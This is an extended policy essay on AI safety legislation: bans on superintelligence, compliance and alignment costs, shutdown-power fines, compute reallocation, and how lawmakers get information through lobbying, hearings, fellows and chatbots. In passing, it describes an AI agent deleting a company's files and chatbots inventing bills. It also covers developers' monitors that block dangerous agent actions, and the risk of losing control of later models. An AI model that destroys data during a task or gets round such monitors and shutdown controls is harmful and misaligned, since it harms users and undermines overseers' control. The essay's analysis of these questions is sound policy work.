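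A legislator can choose a policy without being certain that AI can or can't be made safe. Suppose she thinks there is a 70% chance that researchers will find reliable safety methods in time. She may still support a pause if failure would mean an irreversible catastrophe. A colleague who accepts the same estimate might vote against the pause because he expects a less careful country to build the system first, or because he thinks many people would die during the delay whom AI-assisted medicine could have saved. Since they agree on how likely researchers are to succeed, debating whether AI "can" be made safe would not settle their dispute.

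### What a bill reveals about its sponsor

Bills can be a poor guide to what legislators believe, because legislators often write what they can pass, as Idaho's law on pretrial software showed. But that doesn't explain the bills on superintelligence, whose sponsors have little hope of passing them. Cappelletti thinks the Sanders–Casar bill is unlikely to pass. Sobel's is a private member's bill, and Pinsent Masons notes that these very rarely become law.

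Sponsors of bills with no chance of passing are free to ask for what they really want, but they may have other motives for exaggerating. MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026) notes that members often propose such bills to raise awareness. Sanders made a similar point about the American election campaign in Wu's *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban* (2026): "Candidates have got to start talking about it now." Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) says his bill shows that he believes there is an audience for much more aggressive policy. A legislator who wants attention may ask for a permanent ban when he would be satisfied with a long pause.

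The wording may not be the sponsor's either. ControlAI wrote the British draft with a parliamentary lawyer, so the detailed rules on precursor skills are better evidence of what ControlAI believes than of what Sobel does. They are even weaker evidence of what the bill's other supporters believe. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, signed a letter asking the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support the bill. They supported its general aim, but few are likely to have studied the definition of an "accelerant".

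Sobel, who sponsored the ban, also promoted a government power to shut AI systems down, according to ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*. Such a power is useful only if people can still stop a dangerous system, yet in his speech for the ban he called superintelligence "a force so uncontrollable" that it would endanger British security. The two proposals are compatible, because a shutdown power could serve as a backup if the ban failed, but supporting both suggests that he isn't certain the ban would work. In an article for PoliticsHome, Sobel wrote that the threat of losing control will grow the longer international talks are delayed, which makes control sound like a matter of time and degree. This view of whether the problem can be solved is more moderate than the one in his speech, and closer to what most safety researchers think.

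Sanders's record suggests a different motive, which is to limit the power of the largest AI companies. He proposed the moratorium on data centres months before the Hugging Face attack, and in June he introduced a bill to tax these companies' stock and put the money in a public fund. His press release on the ban says that a handful of "Big Tech oligarchs" must not decide humanity's future. He may well believe that nobody can control superintelligence, but he would have reason to oppose these companies building it even if they could control it.

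An interviewer could distinguish these beliefs by asking each sponsor whether they would lift the ban if researchers demonstrated a reliable way to control superintelligence. Sponsors who said yes would be worried mainly about whether the safety problem can be solved, so research could change their minds. Those who said no would be objecting to anyone having that much power, which safety research would not address.

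## What safety is thought to cost

A legislator who believes that engineers can make AI safe still has to decide whether doing so is worth the trade-offs. When politicians talk about "the cost of safety", they may mean auditors' fees, a less useful chatbot or a lost race with China, though they often treat these as a single sum. Some of these are much easier to estimate than others.

| Cost | What to count | Who can estimate it |
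|---|---|---|
| Paperwork and audits | Staff hours and fees | Economists, roughly, once they know what the rule requires |
| Safety research | Salaries and computing power | Companies, from their own records |
| Lost performance | Worse answers, needless refusals, extra computing | Researchers, for methods that already exist |
| Delay | Months, and what people would have gained in them | Researchers can model the months and economists the losses, but only with strong assumptions |
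| Ground lost to rivals | Changes in a competitor's relative position | Nobody reliably |

### Paperwork and audits

Economists usually estimate the cost of paperwork by multiplying hours, wages and the number of businesses. Rinehart (2025), in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, examines an example for the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank. California had commissioned an official assessment of new privacy rules, some of which concern automated decisions. The state's economists expected a risk assessment to take a business 120 hours in the first year, which would cost $6,768 at an average wage of $56.40 an hour. They didn't know how many of the 52,326 businesses under the privacy law would have to do one, so they averaged three scenarios (a quarter, half and all of them) to get $207 million. The rules on automated decisions added $835 million. The first-year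 total was about $3.4 billion, but $2 billion of that was for cybersecurity audits.

Rinehart considers these figures too low, partly because small firms would have to hire consultants at about $148 an hour. The objection is fair, but the article's ten-year totals seem to contain an arithmetic error. It puts the official cost of the risk assessments at $4–7 billion over ten years. Even at the top of the official range, a first year at $207 million and nine more at $62 million add up to only $765 million. The ten-year figure for automated decisions, $18–28 billion, also looks about ten times too high.

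The article also uses estimates from three chatbots prompted to act as compliance officers. Claude and Grok estimated 400–580 hours for the first risk assessment, while ChatGPT's range of 90–250 hours included the official figure. AEI (2025) used four language models in the same way and estimated that another California bill, AB 1018, would cost a firm $2–6 million over a decade. Nobody checked these answers against the time companies actually spent, so they are weak evidence that the official figures are wrong.

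Cost estimates for the EU's AI Act vary widely too. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027*, attributes to the European Commission an estimate of €23,850–40,400 per system for certain high-risk systems. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) cites estimates of up to €400,000 for some systems, and of up to 17% on top of development costs. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) traces the 17% figure to a 2021 study.

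These percentages don't transfer easily to frontier models. According to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a frontier training programme now costs hundreds of millions of dollars. For a $300 million programme, 17% would be $51 million, while €400,000 would be little more than 0.1%.

The best official estimate of the reporting burden on frontier developers comes from a rule that the US government proposed under President Biden. Officials expected reporting to take 5,000 hours a year across at most 15 companies, or 333 hours each. Trade groups called this far too low, and the head of a payments company guessed that reporting would cost a company $570,000–815,500 a year. Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*), so even the top of that range is only about 13 minutes of its revenue. For the largest developers, the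 cost of reporting is therefore a weak objection to a law.

Legislators may not see any estimate of companies' costs. The California Legislature's fiscal analysis of SB 53 counts costs to the state. It describes several of these, including the cost of enforcing whistleblower protections, as "unknown but potentially significant".

### The dispute over SB 1047

The 2024 debate over California's SB 1047 was largely about costs that nobody could calculate from hours and wages. OpenAI opposed the bill, warning that it would slow innovation and drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of the state. Anthropic, which had asked for amendments, told Governor Gavin Newsom that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Newsom vetoed it, objecting among other things that it targeted the largest and most expensive models whether or not they were used in risky settings.

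The bill would have applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* lists the bill's requirements that were stricter than SB 53's, including annual independent audits and reports of safety incidents within 72 hours. Penalties could have reached 10% of a model's computing cost for a first violation and 30% for later ones, or $10 million and $30 million for a $100 million model. SB 53 allows 15 days for a report and caps penalties at $1 million per violation.

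SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and California's AI industry has not collapsed. Anthropic is still in San Francisco, and its revenue in the first half of the year was more than 13 times what it was a year earlier. But SB 53 lacks the most expensive parts of SB 1047, so this doesn't show that the 2024 warnings about that bill were wrong. Anthropic might have grown as fast under the stricter bill, or faster with no law.

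Nobody seems to have published a measured cost of complying with SB 53. For some companies it may be close to zero, because they published safety frameworks and test results before the law required them. A fair estimate counts only the work a company would not otherwise have done, so a politician who counts all of a company's safety spending as the cost of regulation will greatly overstate that cost.

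### Safety research and the alignment tax

Companies have published little about how much they spend on safety research. In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that developers disclose how they divide their computing power, or compute. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) gives Anthropic's own estimate, which covers only one week.

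That figure allows a rough upper limit in dollars. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) cites Anthropic's stock-market filing, which shows that the company spent $5.56 billion on compute and infrastructure in the second quarter of 2026. If all of that had gone to research, 6% would be about $330 million. Provided the week was typical, the true amount must be lower, because Anthropic also uses compute to serve customers. This excludes salaries. A Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), reports Anthropic's caution that safety research often needs less compute than training a frontier model, so the share understates the company's total effort.

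Some proposed shares are much larger, though they are shares of different things. Gan cites OpenAI's 2023 pledge to devote 20% of the compute it had then secured to aligning superintelligence over four years. In 2024, researchers led by Yoshua Bengio called for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use. A legislator can't tell from these figures how much safety the spending would produce. In Gan's model, doubling safety's share of compute from 5% to 10% speeds up safety learning by only about a fifth, but Gan assumed that relationship because nobody has measured it.

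The "alignment tax" is researchers' term for what a developer gives up to make a model behave as intended. It sometimes includes extra training expense and delay, but here it means lost performance. Researchers can measure it by giving a model the same tasks with and without a safeguard and comparing the quality, speed and price of its work. For example, when OpenAI trained GPT-3 to follow instructions in 2022, the model became worse at some standard language tests. OpenAI's researchers recovered much of the loss by mixing in some of the original training. The additional training took less than 2% of the compute used to train GPT-3 and made the model considerably more useful, so a legislator would be wrong to assume that alignment always makes a product worse.

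In a more recent example, Anthropic monitors its agents on its own systems and blocks actions that look dangerous before they happen. IT之家 reports that in August 2026 the system blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion actions. A second system flags about 100,000 records a week for further checks, and people review only about 50 of them. So the agents lose little work to these interruptions, though the figures don't include the compute the monitors use or the number of dangerous actions they miss.

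Some safety measures reduce sales rather than performance. Nolan reports Anthropic's estimate that 5–7% of its revenue this year came from customers it later found to be breaking its usage policies. For the first half of the year, that share would be roughly $0.8–1.1 billion, far more than any estimate of what its paperwork costs. A company that enforced its rules perfectly would lose most of this revenue.

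Researchers can't estimate the tax for a method that nobody has invented. If a person had to approve every step to keep a highly capable system safe, the system would lose most of its value, but if another AI could do the checking reliably, the tax might be trivial.

### How a belief about cost shapes a bill

Many compliance costs are about the same for small and large companies, so legislators exempt small companies. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) explains that thresholds often spare some businesses burdensome duties to encourage innovation. SB 53 applies its most extensive requirements only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to McGuireWoods' *California’s First-in-the-Nation Frontier AI Law Sets Reporting and Compliance Requirements* (2025).

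A revenue floor measures whether a company can afford to comply, not how dangerous its model is. A new company with billions in investment but few customers could train a very capable model and remain exempt. Nikki Bhargava, the lawyer TechTarget interviewed about the AI Kill Switch Act, expects few companies to reach that bill's $500 million floor. She also thinks shutdown functions will be "costly and burdensome" to build, so the floor spares smaller companies a real expense.

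The Kill Switch Act would also require the secretary of homeland security to consider the burden on small businesses when revising whom it covers. This seems unnecessary when the bill's threshold for coverage is so high, but the secretary could lower it later. Companies would also avoid penalties for trivial violations they corrected within 30 days.

Long deadlines reflect the same concern. The EU postponed its duties for many high-risk systems to December 2027. Mills says this gives companies more time without reducing the cost. A postponement can still save money if companies use it to prepare in a more orderly way, but the public goes without the protection in the meantime, and estimates of compliance costs don't include that loss.

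Companies also want federal law to override state laws so that they don't have to follow many sets of rules. Congress had failed to impose a moratorium on state AI laws before California passed SB 53, according to Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025). How much an override would save depends on how far the state laws differ. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) shows that New York requires companies to report safety incidents within 72 hours, while California allows 15 days. A company could meet both deadlines by always reporting within 72 hours, so complying with two laws need not cost twice as much as complying with one. An override would save more if states began to impose contradictory requirements.

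A federal law that overrides state laws also removes whatever protection they provided. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives this as the main reason for doubting that Anthropic's leaked draft bill would be better than no new federal law. A legislator who considers only the reduced paperwork will miss this objection.

### What the Kill Switch Act's fines would mean

The AI Kill Switch Act, a U.S. House bill on shutdown powers, would fine companies up to $20 million a day for disobeying an emergency order. At that rate, a company that only just met the bill's $500 million revenue threshold could lose a year's revenue from its covered models in 25 days. For other violations the limit is $2 million a day, so reaching the same sum would take 250 days.

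$500 million is about 3% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, or five and a half days' worth.

| | Company at the $500 million floor | Anthropic, first half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Average revenue per day | $1.4 million | $90 million |
| Maximum daily fine | Nearly 15 times daily revenue | 22% of daily revenue |
| Maximum fines over 25 days | All of one year's revenue | 3% of six months' revenue |

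The comparison is approximate because the bill counts revenue from covered technology in the previous calendar year, while Anthropic's figure is for the whole company. The fine looks larger when compared with profit, since $500 million would be nearly a third of the $1.6 billion adjusted profit that Nolan reports for the half-year. By the ordinary measure, which includes the cost of paying staff in shares, Anthropic made an operating loss of $693 million.

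The fine may still be too small for its purpose. If the government ordered Anthropic to shut down all its models, obeying would cost the company about $90 million a day in revenue, while disobeying would cost at most $20 million in fines. Obeying would save Anthropic some computing costs. The attorney general could also sue a company that refused, and customers might leave it. But the fines alone would give the largest developers a weak reason to comply, even though they could ruin a company near the floor.

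A fine set as a percentage of revenue would grow with the company. The EU's AI Act sets fines of up to 7% of worldwide turnover for the most serious violations. Nagrath (2026), in *The EU AI Act’s Costs to American Innovation*, objects that this penalises companies for unrelated business, since AI brings in less than 5% of Microsoft's revenue. The Kill Switch Act could avoid this problem by basing its fines on revenue from covered models, which it already uses for the floor.

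### Delay as a cost and as an aim

Most lawmakers see delay as a drawback of safety measures, but Daniel Kokotajlo wants the delay. In his September testimony to the Senate subcommittee, he estimated that OpenAI and Anthropic each use around half of their compute for AI research and development. He suggested cutting that share to, say, 10%. This would slow the race to automate AI research, and the companies could use the freed compute for useful products, safety research and lower prices.

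Cutting research compute by four-fifths would slow research by less than four-fifths, because researchers can choose the most promising experiments and write more efficient software. In Gan's model, the pace of research varies with the square root of compute, so research with a fifth of the compute would run at about 45% of its original speed. A similar formula in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives about 48%. Both formulas are assumptions about how research works.

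Gan applies the model to an imagined 18-month period that begins when AI can do the coding and ends when it outperforms top experts at everything. In this scenario, total compute doubles every six months. Halving research's share of compute from 50% to 25% delays the end by 4.1 months. By the same formula, the cut to 10% would delay it by about 10 months. That delay would be about 22 months if total compute stopped growing, so its length depends heavily on a forecast. The 18 months come from an example by Kokotajlo's own AI Futures Project, so the model isn't independent support for his proposal.

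His starting figure may also be too low for Anthropic. Gan calculates from the company's filing that at least 73% of its compute spending in early 2026 went to something other than serving paying customers. That spending covers free users and internal work as well as research, so the share for research alone is unknown.

Regulators would have to check that companies had cut the compute they use to make models more capable. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that companies log all their computing work and that auditors inspect the records. In their example, capability research falls from 66% of compute to 20%, and customers receive 51%. They think that companies could cheat a basic version of this system, but that extra measures could limit the error to about 6%. Auditors would also have to separate safety research from capability research, which is hard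 because the same experiment can serve both.

The Institute for Progress would wait before moving any compute. It suggests that the government first identify which automated research poses severe risks and set a threshold. The government would encourage companies to move resources into new applications or safety work only if they crossed that threshold. This avoids an unnecessary delay, but it relies on someone noticing the danger in time.

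Whether a ten-month delay is good or bad depends on what happens during it. Patients might wait ten months longer for a treatment that AI helps to discover, and researchers would have ten more months to find out whether the next system is safe. An economist with a forecast of the treatment can put a price on the patients' wait. The value of the extra research time depends on the chance of a catastrophe and on how much the extra time reduces it, about which experts disagree enormously. Analysts who include the late treatment in a cost estimate but leave out the extra research time have already decided the question against Kokotajlo.

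### Ground lost to China

The cost to American competitiveness is perhaps the hardest to estimate, though politicians often speak of it with great confidence. It depends on how far ahead American companies are, how quickly Chinese companies would catch up and whether the Chinese companies would slow down too. Gan uses the AI Futures Project's judgement that a rival needs about a year to catch up. If so, a ten-month delay would use up most of the lead. If the lead is only six months, the same delay would put the rival ahead. But if the rival advances mainly by copying American models, delaying those models would slow the rival as well.

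Nagrath, writing for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank critical of the EU's rules, argues that compliance costs and fines leave American companies with less money to compete with China. Chinese companies face no comparable burden because their chatbots have only 0.03% of the European market. But American companies also earn far more in Europe, and a Chinese company that won those customers would have to follow the same rules. Nagrath doesn't estimate the total cost of compliance or how much it would reduce the American lead, so the argument doesn't show whether the cost is large enough to matter.

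### Whether safety and innovation trade off

In the short run there is a trade-off, because a chip running a safety experiment can't also train a better model or serve a customer. Anthropic acknowledges in its filing that demand for its compute has historically exceeded supply. A company can buy more chips, but Gan notes that it has to commit to most of them well in advance. Fixed costs also burden small companies most, so a badly designed law could protect the largest developers from competition.

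The opposing case is that some spending on safeguards is an investment in later growth, if they make agents easier to sell and insure. If Mark Beall is right that shutdown features win customers, companies have a commercial reason to build them anyway. TechTarget quotes Bhargava as saying that some companies already ask suppliers for shutdown provisions in their contracts, although no law requires them. Insurance could become another obstacle. Dina (2026), in *Anthropic IPO*, reports the company's warning that "no single insurer" may be able to cover an AI catastrophe, and Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT*, describes its concern about security failures that insurance may not cover.

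*From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a paper on British AI regulation, says that most of the economic gains will probably come from using AI rather than developing it. If so, a rule that applies only to a handful of developers would not affect most of the growth. This argument is stronger for audits than for a pause, because a pause would also delay better models that hospitals and factories could use.

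PYMNTS's *Study Warns Weak AI Rules Can Make Technology Less Safe* (2026) describes an academic study which found that weak regulation can make AI less safe than no regulation would. In that case, the public would bear the cost of the rules and also be less safe, so cheap rules aren't necessarily a sensible compromise.

How much safety conflicts with innovation depends largely on who is harmed when safety fails. If an AI agent deletes a company's files, the company will notice and may switch suppliers, so developers have a commercial reason to prevent this. But a company that buys a cheap, reliable agent has little reason to pay more to reduce the risk that the developer loses control of a later model. Most of the people harmed by such a loss of control would not be customers, so they couldn't influence the developer by switching suppliers.

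## Who informs lawmakers about AI safety

A legislator who wants to know what a safety rule would cost will probably hear first from the companies that would pay for it, because they have figures and employ people to present them. A union official or a computer science professor may have equally useful information but has to ask for a meeting.

### How an office learns about AI

British parliamentarians often have only two to five staff, who handle both legislation and constituents' problems, according to García Martínez. These staff have little time to search for technical papers. In a parliamentary system, civil servants do much of the policy work. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute told Transformer that Congress needs more expertise of its own because it writes the laws itself.

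Offices therefore depend on what other people bring them, and each channel favours some kinds of information over others.

| Channel | What it offers | What it tends to favour |
|---|---|---|
| Hearings | Public answers that others can check later | Well-known witnesses whom the committee's leaders want to hear |
| Staff | Advice from people the legislator trusts | Short documents that a generalist can use the same day |
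| Fellows | Technical skill inside the office for a year or two | Subjects that donors will pay for |
| Lobbyists | Detailed knowledge of how a clause would affect a business | Facts that help the client |
| Advocates | Patient explanation of a neglected problem | The danger that their group exists to prevent |
| Think tanks | Proposals ready to turn into a bill | Findings that support a recommendation |
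| Legislative research services | Balanced reports for both parties | Questions that committees think to ask |
| Chatbots | Immediate answers | Whatever the user already knows to ask about |

Companies have by far the most people talking to lawmakers. Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026) counts 324 lobbyists working for Alphabet, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI in the second quarter of the year, or about three for every five members of Congress. Issue One campaigns against the industry's influence. Its count covers all of these companies' lobbying, and Alphabet's 111 lobbyists and Meta's 86 also work on subjects such as children's safety online, so the total is a poor measure of how often anyone discusses AI safety.

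The companies also want different policies. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, 61% more than a year earlier, but notes that some companies favour more oversight. Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) lists export controls and safety standards among the subjects Anthropic lobbies on. Nvidia sells the chips that export controls restrict. A staff member who hears from both companies will learn more than from either alone, but neither company has much reason to mention a problem that would embarrass both.

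In Britain, the imbalance is clearest in the records of ministers' meetings. A member of Torchbearer Community, a group that works with ControlAI, co-wrote an analysis of these records from late 2024 to the end of 2025 under the username lgonza. In meetings about AI at the UK's technology department, industry outnumbered everyone else by 8.7 to 1. Google and its subsidiary DeepMind had 37 meetings, compared with 28 for all non-industry groups combined. Meeting companies is part of a minister's job, as the analysis acknowledges. The records also leave out meetings with ordinary members of parliament, who are ControlAI's main focus.

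### Six Senate hearings

Hearings are the easiest channel to study because they are public. Leach analysed the six "Oversight of AI" hearings that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, which included 21 witnesses and 15 hours of testimony. Leach marked passages of one to six lines, grouped them by theme and looked for beliefs that witnesses and senators shared. An appendix lists each witness's affiliation.

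| Affiliation | Witnesses | Who they were |
|---|---|---|
| Technology industry | 8 | Executives of OpenAI, IBM, Anthropic, Nvidia, Microsoft and three smaller companies |
| Research, with industry ties | 3 | Gary Marcus, Yoshua Bengio, Margaret Mitchell |
| Formerly in the industry | 2 | Helen Toner, William Saunders |
| Other academics | 4 | Stuart Russell, Woodrow Hartzog, Jeff Jarvis, David Evan Harris |
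| News and broadcasting | 3 | The head of Condé Nast and the heads of two trade associations |
| Government | 1 | New Hampshire's secretary of state |

Only 13 of the 21 participants were current or former technology industry employees or researchers with industry ties, so Leach's description of them as overwhelmingly from the industry is too strong. Leach's text also gives a figure of ten out of sixteen, which doesn't match the appendix. Affiliation is also a poor guide to opinion. Bengio counts towards the industry's share, yet he and Russell had both signed a public letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. Still, none of the six panels included a representative of a union or consumer group.

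Leach found that senators shared three beliefs that industry witnesses expressed, including that AI will bring enormous benefits. Sam Altman of OpenAI hoped that future tools would help with climate change and cancer. Russell valued AGI at $14 quadrillion or more, without explaining the calculation at the hearing. Senators repeated such hopes, sometimes without the witnesses' caveats. Leach objects that benefits on this scale make any present harm, such as automated scams, seem worth accepting.

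Another belief was that nobody can stop AI. William Dally of Nvidia said the genie was "already out of the bottle". Senator Richard Blumenthal, the Connecticut Democrat who chaired the subcommittee, compared AI development to a gold rush and said of a pause, "I don't think it's going to happen." If a pause is infeasible, senators don't have to decide whether it would be a good idea.

Leach calls the third belief "AI nationalism", the view that American companies build technology that carries American values and that light regulation is the American way. Rijul Gupta, the head of Deep Media, contrasted China's state-driven approach with Europe's rights-driven one and America's market-driven one, and warned the senators against China's. Christina Montgomery of IBM asked for "precision regulation" of particular uses instead of the technology itself. Leach reads such remarks as making stricter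 rules look anti-American. But Gupta also told the senators that "something needs to be done", so he was not opposing all regulation.

Leach sees a contradiction in calling AI unstoppable and warning that regulation would stall it. But both claims could be true, because a law might slow American companies while the rest of the world kept developing AI.

### What the transcripts can't prove

Leach writes as a critic of the industry, and argues that AI models copy rather than learn or understand, which many AI researchers would dispute. Leach also set out to find beliefs that reflect the industry's view of progress and the public interest, so the study was likely to find some. The paper doesn't include counts of how often each belief came up or how often somebody challenged it.

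A thematic analysis can show that witnesses and senators said similar things, but not who influenced whom. The order of the hearings weakens some of Leach's examples. Senator Cory Booker used the genie metaphor at the first hearing, but Dally didn't testify until the third. Senator Chris Coons also raised the threat of Chinese values at the first hearing, before Gupta testified at the fifth. These senators may have picked up the ideas from lobbyists or newspapers, or held them already. Senators can also influence the testimony, since they choose the witnesses.

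A senator's remarks at a hearing do not settle what he will support, either. In September 2023, Blumenthal and the Republican Josh Hawley proposed that an independent body should license developers of advanced models, although Leach concludes that Blumenthal was unwilling to consider regulation that would slow AI development or limit the companies' power. To establish the witnesses' influence, a researcher would need to know what senators believed before the hearings and what they did afterward.

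### Expertise inside the legislature

Congress once had its own technology analysts at the Office of Technology Assessment, which it created in 1972. The office produced about 750 reports. According to Transformer, committee heads requested the studies, and a board of a dozen legislators, balanced between the parties, approved them. Newt Gingrich, then the Republican speaker of the House, had the office closed in 1995 as part of a drive for smaller government.

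In *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI*, Moran (2026) calls the office "a resounding success" and says its closure advanced ignorance and deference to industry. Moran writes for a group that campaigns against corporate influence, but support for rebuilding the office extends beyond the left. Kosar and Zach Graves, who now works at the Foundation for American Innovation, argued for rebuilding it in 2018. Graves thinks a modern version would cost nearly $100 million a year. By comparison, eleven technology companies and their leading trade associations spent $41.8 million on lobbying in six months, according to Issue One.

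Congress does have a partial replacement in the science and technology team that its auditing agency, the Government Accountability Office, set up in 2019. The team has grown from 49 people to more than 100, and Kosar considers it "better than nothing".

Even a fully restored office would study mainly what committee heads asked about, and a report that takes a year could be out of date by the time it is published. But such an office can work faster. Germany kept its equivalent, which published a study of generative AI within about six months of ChatGPT's release. Canada has a group of about a dozen experts who regularly advise policymakers. Britain brings people from industry into its technology department for a year at a time and exempts the AI Security Institute from the usual limits on civil service pay. The British measures help ministers more than backbenchers, who still have to question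 what ministers tell them.

### Fellows and their funders

American offices can also get experts who are paid by someone else. The Horizon Institute for Public Service trains people with technical skills and places them in government for one or two years, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* Nine of its fellows have gone to Republican congressional offices and six to Democratic ones, and others have worked at the White House and the Department of Defense.

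The dispute is about Horizon's donors. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* traces Horizon's first $2.9 million to Open Philanthropy, a foundation funded mainly by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Another of the couple's foundations gave Horizon $11.8 million in 2023. Moskovitz has identified with effective altruism, a movement that tries to find out how to do the most good. Many of its members work on AI safety because they fear that advanced AI could destroy humanity.

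Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, hosted a Horizon fellow and introduced the GAIN AI Act, which would give American customers priority over foreign ones for advanced chips. Many effective altruists favour limits on chip exports to China. Banks's office didn't answer when the Examiner asked whether the fellow had helped shape the bill. Even if the fellow did, that wouldn't show that Banks changed his mind, because many national security hawks want the same limits.

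Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, calls the arrangement a conflict of interest and says the AI industry is placing its staff in Congress. That description is inexact because Horizon's main donors are not AI companies, though Open Philanthropy was an early backer of OpenAI. Horizon replies that it takes no policy positions, that host offices direct the fellows' work and that it doesn't screen applicants for ideology. Some fellows have publicly criticised apocalyptic arguments about AI. But a programme can attract people who share its funders' worries without screening anyone, and an office that gets a free expert has little incentive to ask whether that expert shares them.

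In September 2026 the dispute spread well beyond Horizon. *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) describes senior Pentagon officials attacking the movement as dangerous. *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* (Crozier, 2026) questions the independence of organisations that warn about AI. A funder's interests, whether Moskovitz's or Nvidia's, are a good reason to check a claim carefully, but they don't make it false.

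*AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) identifies a less obvious conflict, which is that safety groups may benefit financially from the success of companies they want to restrain. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is waiting for two AI companies to go public, and up to $40 billion a year in future funding depends on it.

### Chatbots in Congress

Staff across Congress use chatbots for speeches, amendments and research, according to *Chatbots are doing the work of Congress with little oversight*, a Washington Post investigation published in the Philadelphia Inquirer. In the summer of 2026, the office of Representative Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, filed a summary of an amendment to a defence bill that still contained the words "Claude responded". The House bought 6,000 licences for Microsoft's Copilot in 2025, and offices use roughly half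 of them. House rules forbid staff to enter constituents' personal information or let AI finalise legislation. Most of the people interviewed didn't know the rules, and nobody knew of a case in which the House or Senate had punished someone for breaking them.

One congressional subcommittee used AI to suggest witnesses for a hearing and to help write the questions. A chatbot would probably suggest people who are already famous, which would reinforce the existing bias in hearings. Companies that Congress may regulate make all the approved chatbots. The investigation describes no case of a chatbot slanting its advice in its maker's favour, but an office could easily check for this by asking several chatbots for a list of witnesses and comparing the answers.

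Senator Tommy Tuberville, an Alabama Republican, talks to ChatGPT about health policy on long drives. He compares it to talking to an expert but admits he can't tell whether it is entirely correct. Staff say chatbots occasionally invent bills. Amber Hulse, a South Dakota state senator, uses AI for policy research and for drafting legislation. Despite the errors, a chatbot might be an improvement for lawmakers like her, who have no full-time staff and may otherwise rely on a lobbyist's summary.

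### Whether advocacy changes minds

lgonza reports that about 48.5% of the British politicians who didn't already support ControlAI's cause signed its statement on extinction risk after a meeting. By 5 May 2026, 125 parliamentarians had signed, and the group had held more than 160 meetings. If the rate applied to 160 meetings, they would account for about 78 signatures. The rate leaves out politicians who signed by email or before their meeting began.

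The figure doesn't show that the meetings persuaded half of those who attended, because these politicians had chosen to attend and there was no comparison group to show how many would have signed anyway. García Martínez also says recruitment became easier after 40 or 50 had signed, and that deepfake scandals made members more interested. The data came from ControlAI, and the analysis argues for giving ControlAI more money, though its writers declare their conflict of interest.

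The statement falls short of what ControlAI wants and doesn't mention a ban. It notes that leading scientists and company heads have described extinction risk as a priority, warns that superintelligence would compromise security, and calls on the government to keep its promise of binding regulation. A Labour MP could sign mainly because her party had made that promise.

Signing a statement on AI risk also doesn't reliably predict what a politician will do. Ted Lieu was the only sitting legislator in the world who had signed a statement on AI extinction risk before ControlAI's campaign began. But in 2024 he told Politico that he would need to know the specific harm before legislating on frontier models, according to *In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand*. Two years later he introduced the AI Kill Switch Act.

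The same caution applies to claims about industry lobbying. Politico reported that Jay Obernolte, after months of conversations with IBM and its allies, said lawmakers increasingly doubted that advanced models were dangerous. By 2026 he was sponsoring the FRONTIER Act. IBM may have influenced him in 2024, but the article can't prove that it did, just as ControlAI's signatures can't prove that its briefings persuaded anyone. LaCasse links the concern in Congress in 2026 to that summer's cyber incidents, which may have mattered more than either side's briefings.

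ControlAI's campaign has still won some political support. Staff and MPs had told the group that nobody would sign a statement containing the word "extinction", but people did. Eleven MPs also co-sponsored the shutdown amendment that ControlAI helped to draft, which takes more commitment than signing a statement. Even if the meetings changed few minds, they may have given sympathetic politicians a way to act on an existing concern.

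A controlled experiment can separate these effects. In *How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information?*, Zelizer (2018) prepared briefings on 16 real bills and gave each of about 75 members of a state legislature four of them, chosen at random. About 19 legislators would therefore have been briefed on any given bill, leaving about 56 for comparison. A think tank titled its interview with him about this work *Policymakers follow informed expertise*. ControlAI could run a similar test by inviting a random half of the members it hasn't yet contacted.

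For *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting*, Schiff and Schiff (2023) emailed American state legislators about AI and measured engagement, which they defined as clicking a link or signing up for a webinar. They did not measure persuasion. Compared with an email that only described the sender, expert information raised engagement by 28% and stories raised it by 34%. One of the stories was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition. If stories attract at least as much attention as evidence, legislators' offices may hear more about dangers that have already harmed an identifiable person than about those that haven't.

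### Safety as a means to other goals

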